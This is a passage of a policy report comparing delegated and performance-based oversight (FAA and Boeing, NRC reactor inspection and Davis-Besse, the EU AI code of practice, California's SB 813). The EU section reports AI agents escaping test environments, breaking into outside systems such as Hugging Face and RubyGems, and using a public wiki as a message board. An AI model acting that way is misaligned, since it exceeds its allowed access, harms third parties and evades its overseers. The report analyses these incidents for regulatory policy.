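In 2019, FAA withdrew Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX. This did not address the design flaw in MCAS, because an inspector who checks a finished plane against its approved design will not find a flaw in that design. Withdrawing the authority made more sense for the 787, whose problems arose in production. But it did not prevent the 2024 accident, in which a door plug (a panel that fills an unused doorway) came off a new MAX. FAA had by then been responsible for the MAX's airworthiness certificates for more than four years.

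FAA gave little evidence for the first step in returning this power to Boeing. It cited a "thorough review" of production quality but published no results. FAA and Boeing then certified aircraft in alternating weeks, which provided a much better test. Because both were certifying the same Boeing models over the same months, FAA could see whether Boeing's staff found about as many problems as its own inspectors did. EPA and OSHA never had such a close comparison for the members of their programs. In July 2026, FAA reported that the two sets of findings had been "comparable" for eight months.

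But the FAA did not publish the number of planes, the findings or its definition of "comparable." Boeing's staff also knew they were being tested, and may have been more careful than they will be in a few years. The test also could not reveal much about rare defects. If each side certified 160 planes in those eight months and one plane in 1,000 had a dangerous fault, there would be an 85 percent chance that none of Boeing's 160 had one. Even a careless inspector would therefore probably have passed no dangerous planes.

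The trial also did not test whether representatives would now tell FAA about a dangerous design. In its two announcements, FAA mentions the 2025 renewal of the overall authorization, which covers that work, but does not explain why it granted the renewal.

### A firm too important to shut down

Boeing has more than 4,800 unfilled orders for the MAX, according to American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s*. Closing the company, or stopping all its production for long, would hurt airlines, suppliers and workers. Boeing's managers know this, so a threat to do either is not very credible.

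Ordinary fines are too small to take its place. In a 2015 settlement of earlier safety cases, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million, with up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. Its gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion, or about $12 million every five and a quarter hours.

The FAA had more success with measures between a fine and closure. It grounded the MAX after the second crash, though it was the last civil aviation authority to do so. The agency later limited MAX production, which reduced Boeing's sales without stopping the factory, and it could raise the limit gradually. A regulator can use measures like these repeatedly because each affects only one product or activity.

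Removal also creates more work for FAA than for OSHA, though OSHA has trouble removing members too. If OSHA expels a factory, it adds one site to its inspection list. When FAA withdrew Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates, its own inspectors had to do the work. Withdrawing all of Boeing's delegated authority would have left 45 people to do the work of 1,500. One reason FAA gave for letting Boeing issue certificates again was that FAA inspectors could then spend more time watching earlier stages of production. That may well be a better use of them, but the extra work also gives the agency a reason to restore a privilege before the company has earned it.

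A government that let AI developers' staff approve their own models would face the same problem. To make a credible threat to remove that authority, it would need enough evaluators to take over at short notice. It could also have them test some models independently and compare their findings with the company's, as the FAA did with Boeing. Because there are only a few major releases a year, the government would learn more if both teams tested the same model than if they took turns.

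### Answers to the six questions

1. **What does the entry test measure, and against whom?** It is an organizational appraisal of the company's staff, facilities, experience and procedures. FAA compares these with fixed requirements, not with other manufacturers.

2. **What oversight does FAA give up?** It lets Boeing's staff make many of the findings on new designs and issue airworthiness certificates.

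3. **What baseline oversight remains?** FAA issues the type certificate, can keep any finding for itself, inspects factories and can ground a plane. On the MAX it had kept the two safety analyses that covered MCAS, then gave them to Boeing shortly before certification.

4. **Who checks members afterward, and with whose data?** FAA's Boeing office does, largely with Boeing's data. In 2015 the inspector general found that FAA's reviews of delegated work often focused on minor matters such as paperwork errors.

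5. **What triggers removal, and does it happen?** Fatal crashes and poor production led FAA to withdraw one power for two models, but Boeing kept its overall authorization. FAA can also remove individual representatives who do their work badly, though it rarely does, and one earlier case of this kind took more than three years.

6. **Does the law authorize it?** Yes. A federal statute explicitly allows FAA to delegate certification work, which FDA lacked for its program, and the 2020 act added conditions.

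## Performance-based inspection of US nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects every commercial nuclear plant in the United States, however well it performs. A plant with a good record avoids extra inspections but still gets routine ones, whereas OSHA exempts its member sites from routine inspections. The NRC has worked this way since April 2000, when it introduced its Reactor Oversight Process. In 2026 it cut routine inspections by more than a third at every plant, partly because the industry had performed well.

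Under the earlier system, the NRC assessed each plant every 12 to 24 months and put the worst on a "watch list," with no clear rule for what happened next. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* notes that the Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of that system's last ten years on the list. The group often criticizes the NRC but credits the new process with rating plants every three months and forcing the agency to respond to bad ratings.

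### How NRC rates a plant

GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) reports that two or three resident inspectors work at each site and that specialists visit from regional offices. In 2005 inspectors spent an average of 77 hours a week on each plant, about 73 percent of it on baseline inspection, the minimum that every plant receives.

The NRC also collects performance indicators from plants every quarter. There were 15 in 2006, including the number of unplanned shutdowns and the reliability of the sirens that warn nearby residents.

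The NRC rates both indicators and inspection findings green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern. For many findings, it estimates how much the problem added to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core.

| Color | Added chance of core damage per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
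| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a plant's chance of core damage is normally 2 in 100,000 a year, but rises to 12 in 100,000 while a backup generator is out of order. If the generator is out for 18 days, about a twentieth of a year, the added chance is a twentieth of 10 in 100,000, or 5 in a million, which is a white finding. A one-day outage would be a green finding, and a six-month outage would be a yellow one.

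The colors determine the plant's column in a published table called the action matrix. The process worked this way in 2006, and the NRC has since changed some of the thresholds. The seven "safety areas" are subjects the NRC monitors, such as emergency preparedness.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything is green | Baseline inspection only |
| 2 | One white, or two in different safety areas | Adds a check of the cause and the repair |
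| 3 | Two whites in one area, any three whites, or one yellow | Adds a broader inspection of its own |
| 4 | Several yellows, one red, or long-lasting problems | Adds its most intensive inspection and requires an improvement plan |
| 5 | An unacceptable loss of safety margin | Orders the plant to change or stop its operations |

A plant manager can therefore work out in advance what a bad rating will lead to, and neighbors can look up the plant's column on the NRC's website.

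### One plant's path through the matrix

GAO describes a typical case, apparently at the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey.

1. **The finding.** A degraded valve caused a drain line to fail in the equipment that removes moisture from steam.
2. **The rating.** NRC rated the finding white. It gives a preliminary color first, so that the operator can submit its own analysis before the final decision.
3. **The change of column.** One white finding moves a plant from Column 1 to Column 2.
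4. **The extra inspection.** The operator looked for the root cause. NRC then inspected its work and judged it adequate.
5. **The return to normal.** NRC asked for nothing more and went back to baseline inspection. A finding counts in the matrix for at least four quarters, even if the operator fixes the problem sooner, so that inspectors have time to notice related problems.

Serious cases take much longer. One plant spent about two years in Column 4 after a steam generator tube failed and the NRC issued a red finding. Inspectors found wider problems with design control, equipment and emergency preparedness, and the operator took several years to fix them all.

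Rating a finding can also be slow. At the plants GAO reviewed, NRC took from 24 to more than 200 days to settle a significant finding's color rating, partly because operators work hard to avoid a white rating. Operators fix the immediate fault in the meantime, according to NRC, but the extra inspection that might uncover related faults has to wait for the rating.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of its reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the nuclear fuel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and corroded more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure and had begun to bulge. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost its cooling water. If the backup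 systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted. In a preliminary estimate, the NRC found that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the problem at Davis-Besse was the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Yet the plant had received only green ratings since the new oversight process began.

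NRC allowed reactors to leak up to 1 gallon per minute from unidentified sources in the cooling system. The Davis-Besse plant leaked about 0.06 gallons per minute or less until mid-1998, and between 0.15 and 0.25 after a repair in 1999. The new rate was as much as four times the old one, but NRC did not treat it as a significant concern because it was still no more than a quarter of the limit. Comparing the leakage with the plant's own earlier rates would have revealed more than comparing it with the fixed limit.

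There were other signs. Workers cleaned boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times, and some contained rust. A plant official said he had shown a resident inspector photographs of rust-colored deposits on the lid in 2000. The inspector did not remember them, but told GAO that he would not have thought them significant. The new process also limited inspection reports to issues of more than minor significance, so the leak no longer appeared in them.

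NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the agency, the plant and the industry could have prevented the damage to the reactor's lid. NRC went about two and a half years between inspections of the plant's system for correcting problems. In 2000, an NRC inspector watched tests on the lid the same week that a video recorded heavy deposits on it.

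NRC officials paid less attention to Davis-Besse because they trusted it, even though the formal rules did not exempt good plants from baseline inspection. NRC considered the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, and regional managers spent much less time discussing plants with that reputation. They sent staff to plants with known problems while important posts overseeing Davis-Besse were vacant.

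The new process was not solely to blame, since the corrosion had gone on for at least four years and the old system had missed it too. More inspectors might not have helped, because the ones at the plant had seen the warning signs without understanding them. NRC's inspector general blamed poor communication, which left senior regional managers largely unaware of repeated reports of boric acid leaks. NRC objected that GAO had not acknowledged how heavily the agency must rely on operators for complete and accurate information. Most regulators rely on operators in this way, but in this case NRC's own staff had much of the information.

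Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. The NRC required more thorough examinations of reactor lids and trained its inspectors to recognize boric acid corrosion. The NRC at first rejected GAO's recommendation to look for early signs of declining safety, arguing that this would amount to managing the plants.

By July 2006, NRC had partly changed its position. Inspectors now had to consider whether each finding reflected a deeper weakness, such as poor decisions or a failure to correct known problems. If the same weakness persisted through three assessments in a row, NRC could ask the operator to evaluate its own safety culture.

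GAO found some support for this approach. At all five plants that reached Column 4 between 2001 and 2005, inspectors recognized a weakness of this kind before or during the plant's time under increased oversight. But any weakness they recognized only after the trouble began would not have given early warning.

### Indicators that seldom leave green

A common complaint is that the indicators are nearly always green, and Davis-Besse was an extreme case. Plants submitted more than 30,000 indicator reports from 2001 to 2005, and only 156 (about 0.5 percent) were outside green. The NRC had set the thresholds so that about 5 percent of plants would exceed each one.

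Inspectors made more than 4,000 findings over the same years. About 97 percent were green, 86 were white, 7 were yellow and 5 were red. No indicator was ever yellow or red, so the 12 most serious ratings all came from inspection findings. This is a strong reason to keep inspecting plants whose indicators look perfect.

Industry officials see the green indicators as a sign of good performance. Several plant managers told GAO that they watch the thresholds closely and act well before they reach one. Acting early makes a plant safer if the manager repairs a pump, but not if the manager only improves the number. One plant always reported green for its emergency warning system, although inspectors noted that the system sometimes failed.

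Later data suggest that much of the improvement is real. In the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), agency staff calculate that reactors have had about half as many sudden shutdowns per year since 2020 as in the first five years of the process. Plants cannot easily hide or redefine these shutdowns. Events and equipment problems that significantly raised the risk of core damage also fell by about 60 percent over 25 years.

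Indicators that are almost always green do little to help the NRC decide which plants need attention. For 2022, 87 of 93 reactors were in the best performance category, according to GlobalSpec's *Annual performance rankings released for US nuclear power plants*.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required NRC to identify improvements to its inspection programs. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process and "reduce unnecessary burdens." NRC began that July by telling inspectors to check the minimum number of items allowed under each procedure instead of the usual number. In February 2026 its staff proposed much larger changes. The table shows the staff's estimates of yearly baseline inspection hours at a typical site with two reactors.

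| Subject of inspection | Before the changes | Staff proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Indicators, problem correction and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The Commission approved the plan in March 2026 with some changes, and NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the overall cut at 38 percent. At least two resident inspectors will stay at each site. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the Commission went further than its staff had proposed on engineering inspections, which will happen every three years instead of annually. But the Commission kept a separate team inspection of how plants correct their problems, which the staff had wanted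 to stop doing routinely.

Several of the changes affect safeguards that failed at Davis-Besse. The team inspection will take place every three years, a longer gap than the one the task force criticized, although resident inspectors will still review samples in between. Inspectors will spend less time on boric acid corrosion. They will generally document a problem only if it has had an actual impact, such as making safety equipment unavailable. Operators must still correct smaller violations, but the public and NRC specialists who might have recognized a pattern will see fewer of them.

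NRC had already relaxed the action matrix in January. A white finding no longer counts if the plant identified the problem itself, though NRC still checks the repair. This gives operators more reason to look for faults. Multiple white ratings also no longer move a plant from Column 2 to Column 3. As a result, a plant with many moderate problems may avoid the broader inspection that might have found a common cause. NRC staff can make most future changes to the process without a Commission vote.

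According to NRC, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the changes "right-size our oversight program" and reflect the industry's strong safety performance. At the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to Examine NRC's Proposed FY 2027 Budget* in May 2026, a senator welcomed the savings in staff and money. NRC staff argued that plants had improved much faster than inspection hours had fallen, since the hours had dropped only about 7 percent between 2000 and the start of the review.

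The staff also warned that inspectors might miss some hidden problems and might take longer to notice early signs of declining safety. Nilsen's CNN report, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, warns that the cuts could lead to more self-policing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticizes a related decision to let plants run their own mock terrorist attacks while NRC watches. NRC stages these exercises at each plant every three years, and the change takes effect after the current round. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) supports a faster and more efficient NRC but urges Congress and the administration to protect public confidence in its independence.

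Plants became safer while NRC inspected them for about 2,000 hours a year, but the trends do not show that plants will stay as safe with 1,245. The staff admitted that they could not calculate how many hours were enough. NRC could have cut the hours at a random half of its sites first and compared the results. This trial would have provided little information about rare disasters, but it might have shown a change in shutdowns or equipment failures. Instead, the staff plan to review the new program by December 2028, with no unchanged plants for comparison. The number of documented findings will probably fall whether or not plants get safer, because NRC raised the threshold for documenting them at the same time.

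Before the cuts, whether a plant received extra inspection depended on its own performance. The cuts lowered baseline inspection for every plant, including the weaker ones, because of the whole industry's record.

### What frontier AI lacks

A trusted-developer regime could copy the main features of the original process, which are a fixed minimum of inspection for every company and a published response to each kind of problem. Resident inspectors would be the easiest part to copy because placing two at each of five to eight companies would take only 10 to 16 people, though they would need enough expertise to recognize warning signs.

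Regulators and AI developers would find it harder to agree on what to measure. The nuclear industry agrees on what counts as an unplanned shutdown, and the NRC worked out the indicators and their thresholds with the industry. AI developers have no equally clear measure of whether they are becoming less safe.

AI also has much less operating history to learn from. US reactors have accumulated more than 4,000 reactor-years of operation, according to Power Magazine. Eight AI companies would need 500 years to accumulate as many company-years. This comparison exaggerates the gap for minor failures, because a popular model can produce a great deal of data in a day. But a new model may fail in ways older ones did not, whereas a pump that has run for decades is fairly predictable.

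The NRC's color ratings also depend on risk models. Engineers estimate how often each part or operator fails, then combine these estimates to find the chance of an accident, even one that has never happened. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system could cause a catastrophe. If testers found that a system could evade its developer's monitoring, a regulator could call the finding serious but could not credibly say that it added a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster.

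Even nuclear risk estimates can be misleading. In 2001, NRC relied partly on one when it let Davis-Besse postpone an inspection of the cracked tubes from the end of December to mid-February. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was so uncertain that its value was questionable. The estimated risk also exceeded the level NRC generally accepted. An AI regulator might do better with simple triggers, such as an automatic inspection whenever someone steals a model or a company breaks its own safety framework. These would be cruder than NRC's color-coded ratings, but companies would still know the consequences in advance.

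### Answers to the six questions

1. **What does the entry test measure, and against whom?** There is no entry test, because the process covers every operating plant. NRC compares indicators and findings with fixed thresholds, not with other plants.

2. **What oversight does NRC give up?** Under the original design, it gave up only the extra inspections that a worse record would have triggered. Since 2026 it has also reduced baseline inspection for everyone.

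3. **What baseline oversight remains?** Each site keeps at least two resident inspectors and a program of routine inspections. NRC can still send a special team after an accident or equipment failure.

4. **Who checks plants afterward, and with whose data?** NRC's own inspectors do, using what they see and what plants report. They used to verify the indicators under a separate procedure, which NRC has now folded into other inspections.

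5. **What triggers removal, and does it happen?** Plants have no special status to lose, but a bad rating moves them to a column with more oversight. This happened to 79 of 103 plants between 2001 and 2005, and five reached Column 4. Closure is much rarer. By 2004 NRC had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania.

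6. **Does the law authorize it?** Yes. Federal law lets NRC inspect plants and order them to close. The details of the process are mostly agency policy, so NRC could cut inspection hours without a new statute, but the law does require security exercises at least every three years.

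## The European code of practice and how its signatories are supervised

The European Union, like the NRC, keeps a minimum of oversight over every company it regulates, whatever its record. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places the same safety duties on every company that offers a sufficiently powerful general-purpose AI model in Europe. A company can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary code of practice or in some other way. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has promised simpler supervision to companies that sign the code, much as a trusted-developer regime would. There is no public evidence that signing has yet brought any company lighter treatment.

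### What the law requires

The act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk," meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The European Commission can add other models because of their number of users or their access to tools, according to its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

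Article 55 of the act gives the developers of these models four duties.

1. **Evaluation.** They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.
2. **Risk reduction.** They must assess and reduce the systemic risks it could pose.
3. **Incident reporting.** They must report serious incidents, and what they are doing about them, "without undue delay."
4. **Security.** They must protect the model and the equipment it runs on from theft and attack.

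Companies report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Commission's new powers. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Before giving such an order, it normally holds talks with the company, which can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

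### What signatories promise

The act describes these duties only in general terms, so the European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft a more detailed code. The Commission, which published the code in July 2025, says they worked through more than 1,600 written submissions. Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. The table groups its ten commitments by subject.

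| Subject | What the company promises |
|---|---|
| Safety framework | To write down how it will assess risks and which level of risk it will accept, and to keep this up to date |
| Risk assessment | To identify and analyze each model's risks, and to decide whether they are acceptable before going ahead |
| Safeguards | To make the model safer and protect it from thieves, including insiders |
| Model report | To send the AI Office an account of the model's risks and safeguards |
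| Responsibility | To say which managers and staff are responsible for risk, and give them enough resources |
| Incidents | To track serious incidents and report them by fixed deadlines |
| Records | To keep documentation and publish summaries where needed |

Every signatory must examine four risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also let independent outside evaluators test their models, with some exceptions. The deadline for a first incident report is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

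The code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Performance Track had a similar weakness. The AI Office is better placed than EPA was, because it receives each company's reasoning and can challenge it, but it has no agreed numerical limit to apply.

### Who signed

A company signs the code by emailing a form to the European Commission. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. Many are small and may never train a model that the safety chapter covers. The larger developers have taken different positions.

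| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused to sign | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the code, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI," according to an article on Mondaq. He objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act's requirements. Meta must still comply with the act.

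### What signatories gain

Signatories mainly get a recognized way to show that they comply. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. A signatory that follows it should therefore have less paperwork and more legal certainty than a company that the Commission has to assess by other means. The act reserves a formal presumption of compliance for companies that follow official European technical standards, so the article on Mondaq overstates the code's legal effect when it says that signatories should benefit from a "presumption of compliance." Signatories can cite their adherence to the code as evidence, but the Commission can still find that they broke the law.

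The European Commission has said that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code. This makes supervision more predictable for signatories, because they know in advance what the AI Office will check.

Companies that don't sign the code must show how their own measures meet the same duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest comparing these measures with the code's and explaining any gaps. The guidelines warn that these companies may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. This applies to xAI for transparency and copyright, since it didn't sign those chapters.

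Signing the code protects companies from fines less than some lawyers suggested. Chambers' *GPAI Code of Practice* describes signatories as "good faith actors" with a one-year grace period from consequences such as fines if they did not carry out all their commitments at once. But the Commission could not fine anyone during that year, so the grace period could matter only if it later tried to punish a company for something it did in those months. Article 101 of the act provides a more lasting benefit by requiring the Commission to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. This could reduce a signatory's fine but doesn't create a safe harbor.

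### What has happened since August 2026

The Commission's powers began on schedule. A 2026 amendment postponed the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as those in regulated products, but did not change the rules for general-purpose models. A separate regulation on how the Commission tests models and decides on fines took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

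The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies before the EU. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office now expected companies to have signed the code or followed its three chapters in another way.

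*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but the Commission did not name them, so the number of signatories among them is unknown. In *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some developers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. She did not give signing the code as a reason.

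Signing may have helped indirectly. The AI Office chairs a task force of signatories and promised them particular help during the first year, so it probably had closer contact with them than with other companies. But the contact varied even between two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. By May 2026, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its new model, while Anthropic had held four or five meetings without discussing access, according to Landauro (2026), in *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models*.

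During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three organizations. Both companies had been in close dialogue with the AI Office and gave it documents voluntarily. The Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as an investigation of both companies, but the Commission treats such requests as a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation. The requests alone don't mean that it has accused either company of breaking the law.

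By September 10, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports. This is a real check on two signatories, but ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and there is no public sign that the Commission has used its own power to order an evaluation. The Commission has not announced a fine or a recall, although a spokesman warned on September 11 that it could recall models "in extreme cases."

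The Commission may have let signatories answer informally at first because it trusted them, because informal questions were quicker, or because the companies happened to cooperate. Even a full list of requests might not show which explanation is right, because Meta is the only large Western developer to have rejected the whole code. Comparing signatories with non-signatories would largely mean comparing everyone else with Meta.

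### Whether the law covers models still in testing

The summer's incidents also exposed a dispute about how the act applies to models before their release. The Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the safety duties last from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. But the act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts had no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models, because the act is built around products on the market.

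The code could partly fill this gap. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested that regulators examine whether companies had kept their promises in the code, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident. But the Commission can fine a company for breaking the act, not for breaking the code alone. If a court decided that the act did not cover a particular test, a signatory might break a promise about that test without legal penalty. This would be a serious weakness for frontier AI, since a dangerous model can do harm before anyone sells it.

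### Whether the code is a trusted-developer regime

The code can reasonably be called an earned autonomy program. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork, more predictable supervision and probably fewer questions. Companies that refuse to sign can expect more scrutiny, although the law gives them the same duties. These incentives resemble those in OSHA and EPA programs.

But a company can sign the code without demonstrating anything. The Commission does not inspect the company first, as OSHA does, or check its legal record, as EPA did. It also keeps all of its powers over signatories. The code is better described as an optional way to meet a shared duty, with some administrative benefits for companies that sign.

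The promise of fewer questions also makes sense without any special trust in signatories, because those that follow the code already send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. Officials then have less reason to ask for the same facts. The FDA similarly hoped to save time with Pre-Cert, but the AI Office still receives evidence about each product.

This arrangement would become a trusted-developer regime in practice if officials stopped checking what signatories told them. They will be somewhat tempted to stop because they have few staff, about as many as the FAA had to oversee Boeing alone. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit at 36 staff. Virkkunen put the AI safety unit at over 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole office, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s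 AI Office*.

### What a signature shows

The Commission describes a signature as a signal of a company's "intent to adhere." A signature is weak evidence of performance because careless companies also have good reasons to sign. Suppose a careful developer has a 90 percent chance of signing and a careless one has an 80 percent chance. If a regulator starts out thinking a company is equally likely to be either, a signature should raise the probability that the company is careful only from 50 to 53 percent. A refusal would be stronger evidence, lowering the probability to 33 percent, but a company may also refuse for legal or political reasons that have little to do with safety.

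In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had not submitted the incident report the act required, even though the company had signed the code, including its reporting deadlines. OpenAI did report a later incident, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but the Commission would not say when it received the report.

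One missed report shows why the AI Office should judge signatories by what they do, though it doesn't show that signatories behave worse than other companies or that OpenAI ignored the rest of the code. Useful evidence would include whether signatories report incidents on time, whether outside evaluators confirm the claims in their model reports, and whether they have ever delayed a release because a risk exceeded their own limit. *From Code to Compliance*, an analysis by the European policy institute interface, likewise argues that the code's success will depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it.

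### Answers to the six questions

1. **What does the entry test measure, and against whom?** There is no entry test. Any provider of a general-purpose AI model can sign by submitting a form, and the Commission does not compare it with other companies first.

2. **What oversight does the Commission give up?** It gives up no legal power. It has promised signatories simpler supervision centered on the code, and has indicated that other companies may receive more requests for information and access.

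3. **What baseline oversight remains?** All of it. Signatories and non-signatories have the same duties under Article 55, and the Commission can question, test, restrict or fine either. The main uncertainty is whether this covers models that are still in testing.

4. **Who checks signatories afterward, and with whose data?** The AI Office does, largely with the companies' own frameworks, model reports and incident reports. Outside evaluators provide another check, and the AI Office can demand access to a model and test it. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

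5. **What triggers removal, and does it happen?** A signatory that does not follow the code cannot rely on it to show compliance, and would have to prove compliance in another way. There is no public case of the Commission removing a company. OpenAI was still a signatory in September 2026, after the missed RubyGems report had come to light.

6. **Does the law authorize it?** Yes. Article 56 of the AI Act provides for codes of practice, as EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, explains, and other articles give the Commission its powers of enforcement.

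## Certification in exchange for protection from liability

Companies that sign the European code can still face fines and lawsuits. Some American researchers and lawmakers want to offer developers a larger reward. Under their proposal, the government would license private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits over harm their AI caused. California's SB 813 began as such a bill in 2025, but legislators removed nearly all of the protection before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026.

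### Two ways to protect a certified developer

Californians can generally sue anyone whose carelessness harms them. The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A judge or jury decides what reasonable care required, often years after a company made its choices. Certification would give the company an answer in advance, and a legislature could decide how much weight that answer carries in court.

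An affirmative defense lets a defendant win by proving an additional fact, even if the plaintiff has proved their case. Here that fact would be that the AI model had a valid certificate. A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care is weaker, because the court assumes that a certified developer was careful but lets the plaintiff overturn that assumption with evidence.

Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital loses $40 million. It sues the developer and obtains internal messages. In them, engineers report that a filter for blocking such requests has stopped working, and a manager tells them to wait until after the next release to fix it. Without a certificate, the developer could well lose, if the court accepts that developers have any duty to guard against misuse.

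With an affirmative defense, the developer shows that its certificate was valid on the day of the attack, and the hospital loses even though the messages prove that the developer was careless.

If the presumption is rebuttable, the hospital can rebut it by showing the court the messages, and the case continues much as it would have without a certificate. If the hospital had not found the messages, it would have lost, but it would probably have lost even without the presumption, because a plaintiff has to prove carelessness in any negligence case. The presumption might still sway a jury or reduce a settlement.

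### SB 813 as first written

State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote California's SB 813, and Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI, sponsored it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), describes the March 2025 version.

The state attorney general would have designated certifiers for three-year terms. Each applicant would have had to submit a plan for auditing AI models and applications. The plan had to address cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear threats; harmful persuasion; and models that act on their own or escape their developer's control. It also had to say how developers would report incidents and when an updated model would need a new certificate. The attorney general could accept or reject a plan but could not change it.

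Certifiers would have checked whether developers took "heightened care" and followed best practices for preventing injury and property damage. They had to withdraw certificates from models that no longer met their requirements. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's own designation on any of five grounds:

- Its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It systematically failed to follow the plan.
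- It lost its independence from the AI industry.
- New technology made its methods obsolete.
- A model it had certified caused significant harm.

In return, certification gave the developer an affirmative defense against claims for injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct. The defense depended on whether the model was certified at the time of the injury. If a certified model caused a disaster and the certifier withdrew the certificate the next day, the developer would still have had a defense against claims from everyone injured on the first day.

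The bill provided little supervision of the certifiers. It set no threshold for their independence and left each certifier to audit its own independence. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organizations likely to qualify, so it stood to gain work from the bill. Fathom says it takes no money from corporations, which addresses a different conflict of interest.

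### How the protection shrank

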